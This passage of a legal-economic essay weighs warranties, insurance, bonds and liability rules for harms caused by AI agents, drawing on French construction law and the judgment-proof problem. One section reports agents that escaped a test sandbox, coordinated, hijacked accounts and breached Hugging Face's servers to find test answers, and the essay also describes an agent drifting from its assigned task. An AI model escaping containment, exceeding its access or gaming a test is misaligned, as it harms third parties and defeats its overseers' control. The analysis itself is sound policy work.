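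Yao would use the logs to find when an agent departed from its assigned task. If the agent changed its intermediate goals without checking with the user, Yao calls this autonomous drift. He compares it to an employee abandoning his work for a personal errand, in which case the law may excuse the employer. He says strict product liability also fits cases of autonomous drift.

Insurers seem to be moving the same way. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* recommends that they ask a business who is accountable for each agent's instructions, how it limits the agent's access, and what it has expressly forbidden the agent to do. None of these questions is about the model's goals. But someone must write the list of forbidden acts, and it will have gaps, as any contract does. The discount-seeking agent would break none of the rules above, because it had permission to order from that supplier and each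 order could be well under the limit.

An audit of the model's internal workings comes closest to the original clause, because it looks for the objective itself. Yao doubts that a court could rely on such methods, but a contract could make the auditor's finding the trigger. The court would then have to check only whether the auditor had reported a hidden objective, and the parties would bear the risk that the auditor was wrong.

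Those mistakes could outnumber the correct findings. Suppose one model in a hundred has a dangerous hidden objective, and an audit detects 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of sound models. Of 10,000 models, the audit would flag 80 dangerous ones and 495 sound ones, so about six payouts in seven would be for models with nothing wrong. These figures are invented, and in 2026 nobody could tell the wholesaler the real ones with much confidence, partly because researchers have few models whose true objectives they know. The auditor also needs the vendor's permission to examine the model, and the vendor may be paying for the audit.

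An unreliable warning is still useful if acting on a false one does little harm. An adverse audit could let the wholesaler suspend the agent and recover its unused fees instead of triggering a large payout, much as poor earnings give a start-up's investors more control. OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its own staff after the attack. When its monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A false alarm then wastes a few hours' work, whereas under a guarantee it could lead to a payout of millions.

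### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit security flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, to look for answers to the test.

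OpenAI says they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that they took three partial datasets of solutions from a different test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it heard from OpenAI.

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. But the agents' objective would be hard to establish in court. Most agents already had the answer the test required but continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. Some stopped their own tasks to gather passwords and access for the group. Others saw what the group was doing and refused to join in. If a warranty stated that "the model" had a single specified objective,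 a court would have to decide which of these agents represented the model.

Hugging Face doesn't need an answer to that question to recover its losses, but most of the guarantees covered so far wouldn't help it do so.

| Guarantee | What it would require | Could it help Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's warranty | A service sold to the claimant that doesn't match its documentation | No; the model mainly responsible was for internal research only |
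| OpenAI's indemnity | An intellectual-property claim against a business customer | No |
| EU product liability | Injury or other listed damage to a natural person | No; Hugging Face is a company |
| Negligence | Loss caused by OpenAI's lack of reasonable care | Possibly |
| A cyber policy held by Hugging Face | Unauthorised access to its systems | Probably, for the costs that the policy covers |
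| OpenAI's professional liability policy | A claim that OpenAI itself did something wrong | Indirectly, by paying a negligence claim |

The main American law against hacking requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker* argues that negligence fits better, because OpenAI chose to disable safety features and run the models in an environment that could not contain them. Hugging Face could add that OpenAI had warning, since an OpenAI team noticed disallowed internet access and messages between agents in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site itself as early as May.

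OpenAI could point out in its defense that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown flaws. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by negligence between strangers, so Hugging Face might have to argue that the interference with its servers was more than a financial loss.

Each company holds part of the evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 events in its own logs, but the records of what OpenAI knew in May are in OpenAI's files. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis of the attack, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). To prove negligence, Hugging Face would probably need a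 court to order OpenAI to disclose earlier records.

A claim on Hugging Face's own cyber insurance would be much simpler. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that typical policies cover unauthorised access, whoever or whatever is responsible. Hugging Face would have to show that its systems had been accessed without permission and that it had incurred covered costs, such as investigating the attack and restoring data. It wouldn't matter whether the agents were trying to pass a test, help one another or cause damage. *When AI Goes Off-Script* expresses more doubt that existing policies cover the acts of autonomous agents, but Stewarts' distinction between the victim's policy and the operator's removes much of this doubt for a victim.

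OpenAI would find its own insurance harder to use. Stewarts, a law firm that advises on such disputes, says that professional liability cover generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator, and that showing an agent had "gone rogue" would probably not be enough. Many policies also exclude harm that the policyholder causes intentionally. An insurer could argue that the agents attacked deliberately and that their intent counts as OpenAI's. Stewarts starts from the view that intent is a human state of mind, so a company doesn't intend what its agent does without its approval. An agent's aims can therefore affect whether an exclusion applies, even when they don't affect whether the policy is triggered.

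How the policy counts events could matter just as much to Hugging Face. Suppose Hugging Face must bear the first $100,000 of loss from each event, as its deductible, and the agents caused $80,000 of loss on each of forty servers. If the attack counts as one event, the insurer pays $3.1 million of the $3.2 million loss. If it counts as forty events, each loss falls below the deductible and the insurer pays nothing.

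### Paying for effects instead of goals

If an insurer can compensate Hugging Face without knowing what the agents were trying to do, perhaps no guarantee needs to mention goals. A supporter of strict liability would say that a wrong objective matters only because of what it makes a system do, so the law should make the developer pay for the harm and leave the developer to find the cause. A developer that must pay for all the harm has the same reason to prevent it whether the cause is a wrong objective or careless programming, and courts don't have to decide which it was.

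This is a good answer when people can see the harm, trace it and put a price on it. The attack on Hugging Face meets all three conditions, as do most failures that vendors' customers are likely to suffer. The drafting exercise also supports the argument, since every fix to the clause about objectives turned it into a clause about something else.

A guarantee triggered by an AI system's conduct can apply before anyone suffers a serious loss. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, more than six weeks before the agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A guarantee that charged OpenAI a fixed sum for any escape from a test environment would have applied on 26 May. But only OpenAI had the records, and the managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know that the agents had built a message board. A developer that had to pay for every escape would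 have a reason to monitor its agents less closely, unless the contract also required it to keep logs and let an outsider read them.

A guarantee can cover an AI system's effects instead of its goals, but a customer who doesn't notice a loss won't claim for it. The discount-seeking agent made the wholesaler pay a fifth more for its stock, and an inattentive buyer could mistake that increase for ordinary inflation.

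A deeper problem is that a harmful objective may not show in an agent's conduct at first. Suppose an agent's objective leads it to misuse a company's money only once it controls most of the company's payments. Until then, its record is as clean as a sound agent's, and the conduct clause costs neither agent's vendor anything. An insurer that set premiums by past claims might lower them each year while the agent gained more control. The warranty may also expire, and the legal deadline for claims may pass, before the objective has any visible effect.

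Copies of the same model may share the objective, so it could harm many customers in the same week. Leung and colleagues list six conditions that make a risk insurable, including that losses are independent and that the largest possible loss is limited. A wrong objective shared by thousands of agents could violate both. If the damage exceeded what the developer and its insurers could pay, or left nobody to make a claim, even a perfectly drafted conduct trigger would have given the developer too little reason to look for the objective beforehand.

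## Guarantees for defects that appear years later

A new house can have a defect as well hidden as a wrong objective in an AI system. If the foundations are too shallow, the walls may not crack for years, and by then the builder may have gone out of business. The French Civil Code of 1804 made architects and builders liable for ten years if a building failed because of bad construction or bad ground. A law of 4 January 1978 widened that liability and made insurance for it compulsory.

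### Who is liable, and for what

The Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à la responsabilité et à l'assurance* (1977), the final text of the 1978 law, applies to architects, contractors, anyone else the owner hires to design or build, and anyone who sells a building after having it built. The owner must show serious damage connected with a firm's part of the work, but needn't show that the firm was careless. The firm then avoids liability only by proving that the damage had an outside cause, and a defect in the ground doesn't count as one.

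The maker of a component can be liable alongside the builder if the maker designed the component to meet precise requirements set in advance, and the builder installed it unmodified and according to the maker's rules.

The law sets three periods, which all start at handover, when the owner formally accepts the building.

| Period | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|
| 1 year | Every fault the owner notes at handover or reports in writing during the year |
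| At least 2 years | Equipment that someone can remove without damaging the building |
| 10 years | Damage that threatens the building's soundness or makes it unfit for its purpose |

A glossary from INC, the French consumer institute, gives large cracks and inadequate foundations as examples of damage to a building's soundness. A danger that has not yet caused damage is harder to classify. In a case before the Cour de cassation (2022), France's highest civil court, flat owners complained of unconnected vents and a missing layer under the roof. The lower court had noted that the risk to the occupants had not materialised within ten years, but the owners argued that the risk alone made the building unfit. In 2005 the Cour de cassation had accepted a similar argument about a house that did not meet the earthquake code, although no earthquake had struck it.

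No contract can exclude or limit the ten-year liability. If a builder sold a house "as is", a French court would ignore those words.

### The builder's policy and the owner's policy

The law requires two insurance policies for the same damage. The builder must have liability insurance when work starts, and that cover lasts as long as the liability does, whatever the policy's terms. If the builder becomes insolvent, the owner can claim directly from the builder's insurer. If an insurer turns a builder down, the builder can ask a public pricing office to set a premium. An insurer that still refuses cover risks losing its licence.

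The owner must also buy a policy before work starts, and it passes to later owners. It pays for repairs before anyone has established who was responsible. The owner's insurer can then recover the money from the insurers of the builders at fault, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale.

An invented claim shows how the two policies fit together:

- **15 March 2018.** A couple accept a new house that cost €300,000, and the ten years begin.
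- **15 March 2019.** The one-year guarantee ends and the owner's policy takes effect.
- **June 2021.** The builder goes bankrupt.
- **May 2022.** The couple sell the house to a family, who inherit the policy.
- **October 2024.** In the seventh year, a wide crack opens across an outside wall.
- **4 November 2024.** The owner's insurer receives the family's claim and sends an expert, who finds that the foundations are too shallow.
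- **3 January 2025.** The insurer's 60 days to accept or refuse the claim run out. It accepts.
- **2 February 2025.** The insurer's 90 days to make an offer run out. It offers €80,000 to deepen the foundations, and the family agree.
- **17 February 2025.** The insurer's 15 days to pay run out, and the family have their money.
- **2026.** The owner's insurer recovers €50,000 from the bankrupt builder's insurer and €30,000 from the insurer of the engineer who approved the foundations.

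The family get their repairs without suing anyone, and the builder's bankruptcy costs them nothing. If the insurer had missed the January deadline, the family could have notified the insurer and started the work themselves. According to the Cour de cassation (2021), the insurer would then have owed interest at twice the legal rate. At a legal rate of 4%, that would be €6,400 a year on €80,000. The compulsory policy covers only repairs, so the family would need optional cover to get back, for example, €6,000 spent on renting a flat during the work.

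### Costs, claims and failed insurers

AQC, France's agency for preventing building defects, puts premiums for the two policies at €3.18 billion in 2024 (*Observatoire de la Qualité de la Construction*, 2026). That is about 1.5% of the building industry's turnover, although some of that turnover comes from maintenance that doesn't need this cover. Insurers paid €1.29 billion under owners' policies that year, up 20% on 2023 and 77% on 2015.

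Those payments far exceeded the €836 million that owners paid in premiums in 2024, but this doesn't mean the policies lose money. Many of the claims came from policies sold years earlier, and the insurers will recover part of the cost from builders' insurers. *Quelques statistiques concernant le marché français de l'assurance construction* (2018), a study by the French insurance supervisor ACPR, found that insurers recovered 46.4% of claims costs under owners' policies sold from 2002 to 2010. At that rate, recoveries would reduce the €1.29 billion to about €690 million.

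Builders' policies depend heavily on investment income. In the same study, the expected cost of claims was 129.6% of premiums net of selling costs for builders' policies, compared with 88.1% for owners' policies. An insurer can cover the shortfall because it receives the premium when work starts and may not pay claims for years. A premium of €100 invested at 4% grows to about €132 in seven years.

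The delay also makes mistakes hard to notice. ACPR warns that a new insurer may wait decades to learn the full cost of the policies it sold in one year. ACPR's own loss figures are partly estimates, since they include only five years of claims on the 2010 policies. They also omit insurers supervised in other European countries. According to ACPR (2018), five such insurers active in France had to stop trading in the two years to July 2018, and four of them sold owners' policies. ACPR did not yet know how badly this would affect their French customers.

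Some owners may never buy the policy. In the mid-2000s, a member of parliament passed on house-builders' complaints that people were ignoring the duty to insure (Assemblée nationale, *maisons individuelles*). The 1978 law's criminal penalties did not apply to people building a home for themselves or close family.

### The inspectors

The 1978 law also introduced independent technical inspectors. They advise the owner, mainly on soundness and safety, and the government can make them compulsory for buildings that could endanger many people. Inspectors need a state licence and may not design, build or act as expert witnesses. They bear the same automatic liability as the builders, within the task the owner gives them, so an inspector who fails to notice that the foundations are too shallow may have to help pay for the repairs.

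Nobody can use the national claims data to measure how many defects inspectors prevent. AQC has used machine learning to predict defects from 800,000 damage records, but could match only a quarter of those records to a building. It also found no large-scale data on how builders had carried out the work, including whether an inspector was present.

There is better evidence that examining the ground helps. Shallow foundations accounted for 6.2% of reported defects in houses from 1996 to 2005 but only 1.4% from 2023 to 2025, and AQC's experts attribute much of the fall to compulsory soil studies. Because these are shares of all defects, part of the fall could come from a rise in other defects. The remaining faults are expensive, accounting for 9.8% of the repair costs for houses from 2022 to 2024 according to AQC's *Observatoire de la Qualité de la Construction* (2025).

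### Britain's new-home warranties

British law doesn't generally require builders to insure new homes against defects, but mortgage lenders usually insist on a warranty. The best-known provider is the National House Building Council (NHBC). Under its standard ten-year warranty, the builder must correct breaches of NHBC's technical standards during the first two years. For the remaining eight, NHBC insures the owner against damage to listed parts of the home caused by the builder's failure to meet those standards.

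British owners can claim in fewer cases than French owners, because they need both damage and a breach of the standards. NHBC writes the standards, inspects the building work and insures the result, jobs that French law separates. AIUC's arrangement for AI agents is similar to NHBC's. An insurer that pays for the faults its inspectors miss has a reason to inspect carefully, but it also earns money from the builders it approves. The French inspector works for the owner and doesn't sell insurance.

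### Would the same guarantee work for an AI model?

Nobody designed these schemes for AI, so the case for applying them to a model rests on analogy. On French terms, the wholesaler's vendor would have to guarantee the purchasing agent against hidden defects for ten years. The French scheme works partly because of five features of buildings, and a model shares few of them.

The first is physical evidence, such as a damp ceiling or a cracked wall that is still there when the expert arrives. Two thirds of the defects reported to AQC from 2023 to 2025 were leaks, and another 11% concerned stability. A model could be even better evidence, because its files don't decay and an expert could run them again years later. But the customer of a hosted model never holds the files, and the developer may withdraw the model within a few years. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the files of its publicly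 released models for as long as the company exists. A claimant would need them most after the company had closed, so a stronger rule would require an outside archive of each version, including the instructions and software used with it.

Building experts can also usually agree on the cause of a defect, because they can dig beside the wall, measure the foundations and compare their depth with the soil study. An expert who had an AI model's files would still struggle to prove that the model has a wrong goal. In the earthquake case, a court could treat an undamaged house as defective because engineers could check it against a building code. No comparable code exists for a model's objectives.

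The French scheme pays the owner before anyone agrees on who is liable, which makes it more promising for AI than it first appears. The wholesaler's own insurer could pay for an unauthorised order in the same way, then argue with the vendor and the model's developer later. French insurers generally accept one expert's report for all sides, which makes the later argument cheaper. AI insurers could agree to do the same, but they would still need an expert who could tell a faulty model from faulty instructions.

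If they couldn't, recoveries would disappear. A French owner's insurer that recovers 46.4% of its claims bears 53.6% itself, so without recoveries its claims would cost it about 1.9 times as much. The wholesaler would pay a higher premium, and the developer would lose its financial reason to find the defect. The French rule for component makers wouldn't restore that reason in most cases, because it covers only components that the builder installs unmodified, and AI vendors often retrain a model or add their own instructions.

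Repair costs limit what the ten-year guarantee can pay. Even the worst structural defect in the family's house would cost little more than clearing the site and rebuilding. The wholesaler's agent costs $200,000 a year but could lose the wholesaler $20 million. A guarantee limited to repairing the agent wouldn't cover that loss, though it would be easy to insure, because a developer can correct one model and send it to every customer. A builder with a thousand shallow foundations would have to spend €80,000 on each, or €80 million in total.

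Buildings also mostly fail one at a time, but some defects are shared by many buildings. Bathroom fittings rose from 1.3% of reported defects in French houses in 1996–2005 to 7.7% in 2023–2025, and AQC's experts blame badly installed level-access showers in particular. In Britain, the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 led inspectors to find dangerous cladding on hundreds of other blocks, and the government has had to pay for much of the repair. Such defects often give some warning, since a faulty type of shower won't leak in every house at once. AQC reviews about 7,000 expert reports a year to spot these patterns early.

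If a wrong objective causes harm only in certain market conditions, copies of a model may all fail at once, without early warning, and produce the correlated losses that insurers already fear. Faults that appear gradually are easier to fix in a hosted model than in houses, which a builder has to visit one by one. A developer that learns of such a fault from the first few customers can correct the model for everyone within days.

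Finally, a French building has one handover date, but a hosted model may change every month. If each update started a new ten-year period, the developer's liability would be extended every time it updated the model. With a single period that updates didn't restart, a defect introduced late in the tenth year could have only weeks of cover. EU product law restarts its time limit only after a substantial modification. Even under that rule, a vendor that updated its agent monthly for two years would have supplied 24 versions, and the wholesaler might have to prove which of them had the defect.

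A model that its developer withdraws after two years can still cause harm in year seven, through faulty code it wrote, records it altered, or a later model that learned from its output. By then the vendor may have gone out of business, and the customer will need an insurer that is still operating. French builders can buy cover from SMABTP, a mutual insurer that has served the construction industry for 165 years and reported holding 245% of its required capital at the end of 2024. The specialist AI insurers are only a few years old, although larger companies back many of their policies.

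AI vendors generally renew liability insurance each year, and many policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If the vendor closed in 2028 and the wholesaler found altered records in 2030, there might be no policy left to claim on. A legislature could copy the French rule and make cover last as long as the vendor's liability, with the premium due at the start. The insurer would then have to price ten years of risk before any customer had used the model.

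## When the developer cannot pay

A company can be unable to pay while it is still in business, because one accident may cost more than everything it owns. Its victims then go partly unpaid. The company also has no financial reason, before an accident, to prevent damage beyond what it can lose. In Shavell's model (*The Judgment Proof Problem*, 1986), someone with $30,000 treats an accident that would make him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that would cost him $30,000.

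Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion, and each year there is a 1% chance that its model causes $100 billion of harm to outsiders. The developer could halve that chance by spending $200 million a year. This would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year, two and a half times the cost. But the developer can lose only $10 billion, so the precaution saves it an average of just $50 million a year, and it doesn't spend the money. It would need to have at least $40 billion to lose before the precaution paid for itself.

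The developer may also release a model that it should have held back. Without the precaution, the model causes $1 billion of harm a year on average, but the developer pays only $100 million of that in damages. The developer would therefore release it for a yearly profit of $300 million, although outsiders lose more than three times as much. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

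These figures assume strict liability. Under the negligence rule, a developer that takes the required care owes nothing, so the precaution removes all of its expected liability instead of half. The precaution is then worth its cost once the developer has $20 billion at stake. A developer with $30 billion would take it under negligence but not under strict liability, provided a court could tell whether it had. A developer with $10 billion would not take it under either rule.

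### When limited assets make care cheaper

In 1990 the economist Randolph Beard pointed out an opposing incentive to take precautions. If a company goes bankrupt after an accident, the money it spent on safety would otherwise have gone to the victims, so they bear part of the cost of its precautions.

Being unable to pay for all the harm it might cause can even lead a developer to take too much care. Suppose a company with $9 million has a 60% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and could cut that chance to 50% by spending $1.5 million. The precaution prevents only $1 million of harm on average, so it isn't worth its cost. But without it, the company expects to lose $5.4 million. With it, the company spends $1.5 million and has a 50% chance of losing the remaining $7.5 million, for an average total of $5.25 million, so it takes the precaution.

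Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that the effect matters less when accidents are unlikely. For the developer with a 1% risk, it reduces the effective cost of the $200 million precaution by only $1 million. Trout adds that the effect applies only to precautions that make harm less likely, not to those that make it smaller.

Beard's effect also complicates the comparison between liability rules. Shavell found that negligence leads to more care than strict liability when care costs only effort, but *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds the opposite when care costs money. In the developer's case, though, the effect lowers the stake needed under strict liability only from $40 billion to $39.8 billion, so negligence still does better.

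### Small firms in dangerous industries

If companies respond to liability as the model predicts, some should move dangerous work into small firms with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this in 1990 by comparing American industries with different levels of worker exposure to hazards such as carcinogens, whose effects may take decades to appear. From changes in the number of small firms between 1967 and 1980, they estimated that attempts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations by roughly 20%. However, small firms can multiply in an industry for other reasons, and a count of companies can't show whether the new ones were less careful.

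Oil and gas wells provide more direct evidence. A driller that goes bankrupt can leave behind "orphan" wells, which may leak into groundwater until someone else pays to seal them. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring drillers to provide a bond. A driller could pay an insurer a premium to promise the state a fixed sum if the driller didn't clean up. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that insurers base premiums on a driller's safety record and its ability to pay for environmental damage.

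Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the effects of this rule by comparing firms that already had a bond with similar firms that didn't yet need one. This comparison was possible because Texas required each firm to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, from March 2002. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms couldn't choose to comply late.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
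|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells orphaned by departing firms | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |

These figures come from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. It also reports that the rate of rule violations fell by about 23%, and that oil and gas output at the smaller four fifths of firms fell by about 5% when they became subject to the bond requirement. Their output hardly changed at licence renewal in other years, which suggests that the bond caused the fall in output.

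Better practices explain only part of the improvement. The drillers with the worst environmental records left the industry, and larger firms with better records took over most of the production. So the rule worked partly by removing firms that had been profitable only because they could leave their costs to others.

A bond can still be too small. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in Texas in a single year, leaving many wells abandoned. Although the state collects bonds from drillers, Virginia Palacios, who runs Commission Shift, warned that taxpayers would have to pay to seal the wells. In New Mexico, ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* found 401 wells left by Remnant, which filed for bankruptcy within four years of arriving there. Sealing a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000,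 according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*, so sealing all of Remnant's would cost between about $8 million and $72 million.

Companies can also sell a liability to someone who won't be able to pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms, and that wells are less likely to be sealed after a sale. An AI developer could do something similar by selling a risky model to a start-up with few assets. A bond wouldn't prevent this unless the buyer had to provide one too.

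### Which AI companies could pay

In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected liability of $20 billion, which he judged the most any company could insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought the same liability could plausibly bankrupt many start-ups, possibly including OpenAI and Anthropic, though those two might raise the money from investors.

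Anthropic has since become much richer. Its prospectus lists $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to thezvi, a newsletter about AI. The total of $131.7 billion is more than six times Trout's $20 billion and would cover the $100 billion harm in the example, so Anthropic would have enough at stake to take the precaution.

But Anthropic may have spent the money by the time a court orders it to pay. According to the Wall Street Journal's reading of the prospectus, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. The newsletter itself estimates Anthropic's computing commitments at about $800 billion.

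If Anthropic went bankrupt, these suppliers would compete with the victims for what was left. Suppose the victims were owed $100 billion, the suppliers claimed the full $450 billion, and everyone had equal priority. The $131.7 billion would cover 24 cents of each dollar owed, so the victims would receive about $24 billion. But the suppliers could probably rent their computers to other customers, and would then claim much less. If they claimed $50 billion, the victims would receive about $88 billion.

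A developer may also have more to lose than its balance sheet shows. Trout criticises the judgment-proof model for counting only current assets, when bankruptcy would also cost a company its future profits. Managers may also care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires it to weigh its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. These considerations can make a developer more careful, but they don't increase the money available to compensate victims.

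Smaller developers have far less. Trout put the annualised revenue of Cohere, a Canadian developer, at about $100 million in 2025, and that of its French rival Mistral at about $30 million. Such companies' assets are mostly software, brands and the knowledge of their staff. A court can't easily turn these into compensation, especially in California, where employers can't enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor.

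Developers of open-weight models range from very large companies, such as Alibaba, to small start-ups. If a small developer goes bankrupt, there is a particular problem because other people can go on running its model. The developer can't withdraw the copies, and it may never have charged fees that could have paid for insurance.

Companies that build agents on other firms' models may be the least able to pay. Suppose the wholesaler's vendor has 100 customers, each paying $200,000 a year, and keeps $5 million in the bank. It could promise to cover the wholesaler's $20 million loss in full but could pay only a quarter of it. Unless an insurer backed the promise, it would therefore be weak evidence that the agent was good.

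### Requiring assets, bonds or insurance

Before a company does something dangerous, a government can require it to show that it could pay for the harm. The government might set a minimum level of assets, or require a bond or liability insurance. The table applies these rules to the developer with $10 billion, under strict liability, assuming that the insurance premium equals the average payout.

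| Requirement | What the $200 million precaution saves the developer each year | Does the developer take it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | No |
| $10 billion bond from its own money | $50 million | No |
| $50 billion of assets, which it raises from investors | $250 million | Yes |
| $100 billion of insurance, priced by an insurer that can see the precaution | $500 million | Yes |
| $100 billion of insurance, priced by an insurer that can't see it | Nothing | No |
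| $20 billion of insurance, priced by an insurer that can see it | About $150 million | No |

The bond makes the victims more likely to be paid, because it stops the developer from spending the $10 billion or moving it to another company. It doesn't change the developer's incentive, because the developer could already lose that money. The Texas bonds also changed drillers' incentives, because most small drillers needed an insurer's backing and the insurer could charge a careless driller more.

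Insurance for the full $100 billion gives the best result if the insurer can see the precaution, but nobody sells that much. With $20 billion of cover, the most that Trout thinks commercial insurers could provide, the precaution lowers the premium by $100 million and the developer's own expected loss by about $50 million. These savings are still about $50 million less than the precaution costs, so this much cover would not make it worthwhile for the developer.

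The developer wouldn't buy such insurance voluntarily. If it took the precaution, full cover would cost it $500 million a year, and nine tenths of that would go towards damage it could never be made to pay for. Shavell therefore considered making insurance compulsory in his 1986 article.

Requiring assets has a different drawback, which Shavell's 2005 article illustrates. Suppose each start-up in a group has a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm, however careful it is. The average harm is $10 million per start-up. Two thirds of the start-ups have a product worth $5 million and should not release it, while the rest have a product worth $15 million and should release it.

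A start-up with assets below $50 million expects to pay less than $5 million in damages, so it will release a product whether it is worth $5 million or $15 million. To stop releases of the $5 million products, which are not worth releasing, the government must require assets of $50 million. But this also stops a start-up with $20 million from releasing a $15 million product. Compulsory insurance would cost $10 million, which that start-up could afford. The owners of the $5 million products would give up because the insurance would cost more than their products are worth.

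Insurance can do worse than an asset requirement if the insurer can't observe how much care the company takes. Suppose a company with $50 million might cause $100 million of harm, and spending $2.49 million on a precaution would cut the chance from 15% to 10%. The precaution reduces the company's expected loss by 5% of its assets, or $2.5 million, so it is just worthwhile. Now suppose the company must pay $4 million for a policy that covers only part of the harm, so that an accident would still bankrupt it. The company then has only $46 million left to lose, so the precaution reduces its expected loss by only $2.3 million and is no longer worthwhile to the company.

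An insurer can check some of an AI developer's precautions, such as running a specified test or restricting who can copy a model. It would be much harder to judge how thoroughly the developer had searched the model for wrong objectives, particularly if the search found nothing. Compulsory insurance could therefore encourage the precautions that insurers can check while weakening the developer's reason to search thoroughly for wrong objectives.

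Another remedy is to make a richer company liable as well. If the law held the developer of the underlying model responsible for an agent vendor's accidents, the developer could refuse to supply careless vendors or write safety conditions into its contracts. This works best if the developer can see what the vendor does. Shavell also considers banning liability insurance, so that companies have more to fear from an accident. The Soviet Union banned it, apparently for this reason.

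He is more sceptical of these requirements when the likely victims are a company's own customers, who will already pay more for safety if they understand the risk. The case for compulsory cover is therefore stronger when the victim is the shopkeeper whose website crashed than when it is the wholesaler, though it also applies to the wholesaler if the wholesaler can't judge the agent's quality.

### Do insurers make their clients safer?

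Compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers do more than collect premiums. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can do much of a regulator's work, because they must estimate how likely harm is and decide which precautions are worthwhile. Trout lists examples from both sides of the debate that followed. Some insurers have enforced safety codes, audited their clients and paid for research. American car insurers, for instance, jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could organise this much more easily than millions of drivers could.

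Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz were much less convinced in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They pointed to insurers that failed to control moral hazard or underpriced policies to win customers. Some even encouraged clients to complete box-ticking exercises or hide information to avoid liability.

Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff extended this criticism to AI in 2025, using cyber insurance as a warning. Their earlier research with Daniel Woods found that after a hack, lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down what went wrong, because the victims could use a written report in court. This may protect the client, but it deprives insurers of the information they need to work out which precautions prevent attacks.

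Texas's bonds and cyber insurance give such different results partly because insurers can judge the risk from a well more easily. An unsealed well stays where it is, and state inspectors record violations, while a company's defences against hackers are harder to inspect and the hackers change their methods. AI risk looks more like cyber risk, especially for harm that comes from a wrong objective. But Texas also made its bonds compulsory, whereas companies can usually choose whether to buy cyber insurance. An insurer that demands expensive precautions from voluntary customers may lose them to a competitor.

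Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if insurers have better incentives than their clients and can overcome the moral hazard that the cover creates. Whether it does depends on the type of client and risk, the type of insurer, and how many insurers compete. He thinks insurers could help most with rare catastrophes that harm third parties, because developers already lose customers over everyday failures.

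He no longer regards a lack of assets as the main reason developers take too little care, as he did in earlier work. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for customers matters more, as does the fact that a developer pays the full cost of safety research while its competitors share the benefits.

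Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance requirement:

- It would apply to a few major developers.
- It would cover catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude.
- Developers could not satisfy it with a captive insurer of their own.
- The rules would encourage a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual.

One insurer for the whole industry could fund safety research without worrying that a competitor would benefit from it. It also couldn't lose clients to a more lenient insurer.

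Trout works for AIUC, an AI insurer that could gain from a law requiring companies to buy insurance. His proposal does not obviously promote the company, though, because AIUC's policies cover at most $50 million and the largest developers would need a different insurer.

Trout's thought experiment raises a problem for his own proposal. If having to keep $20 billion in cash wouldn't change how Altman or Musk behaved, a yearly premium probably wouldn't either. With a 1% chance of a total loss in any year, $20 billion of cover would cost about $200 million a year before the insurer's other charges. The mutual's power would come mainly from its ability to refuse cover, because a developer without cover couldn't legally operate.

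The developers would then own the body that decides whether they may operate. Each would have some reason to want strict rules for the others, because if five developers shared losses equally, a $20 billion accident at one would cost each of them $4 billion. But all five would save money if the mutual overlooked a precaution that none of them wanted to take.

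## Nuclear liability caps as a model for uninsurable risk

American nuclear power companies already share losses in much the way Trout suggests for AI developers. If an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors must help pay. In return, the law limits what any of them can owe. The scheme comes from the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to persuade private companies to build reactors.

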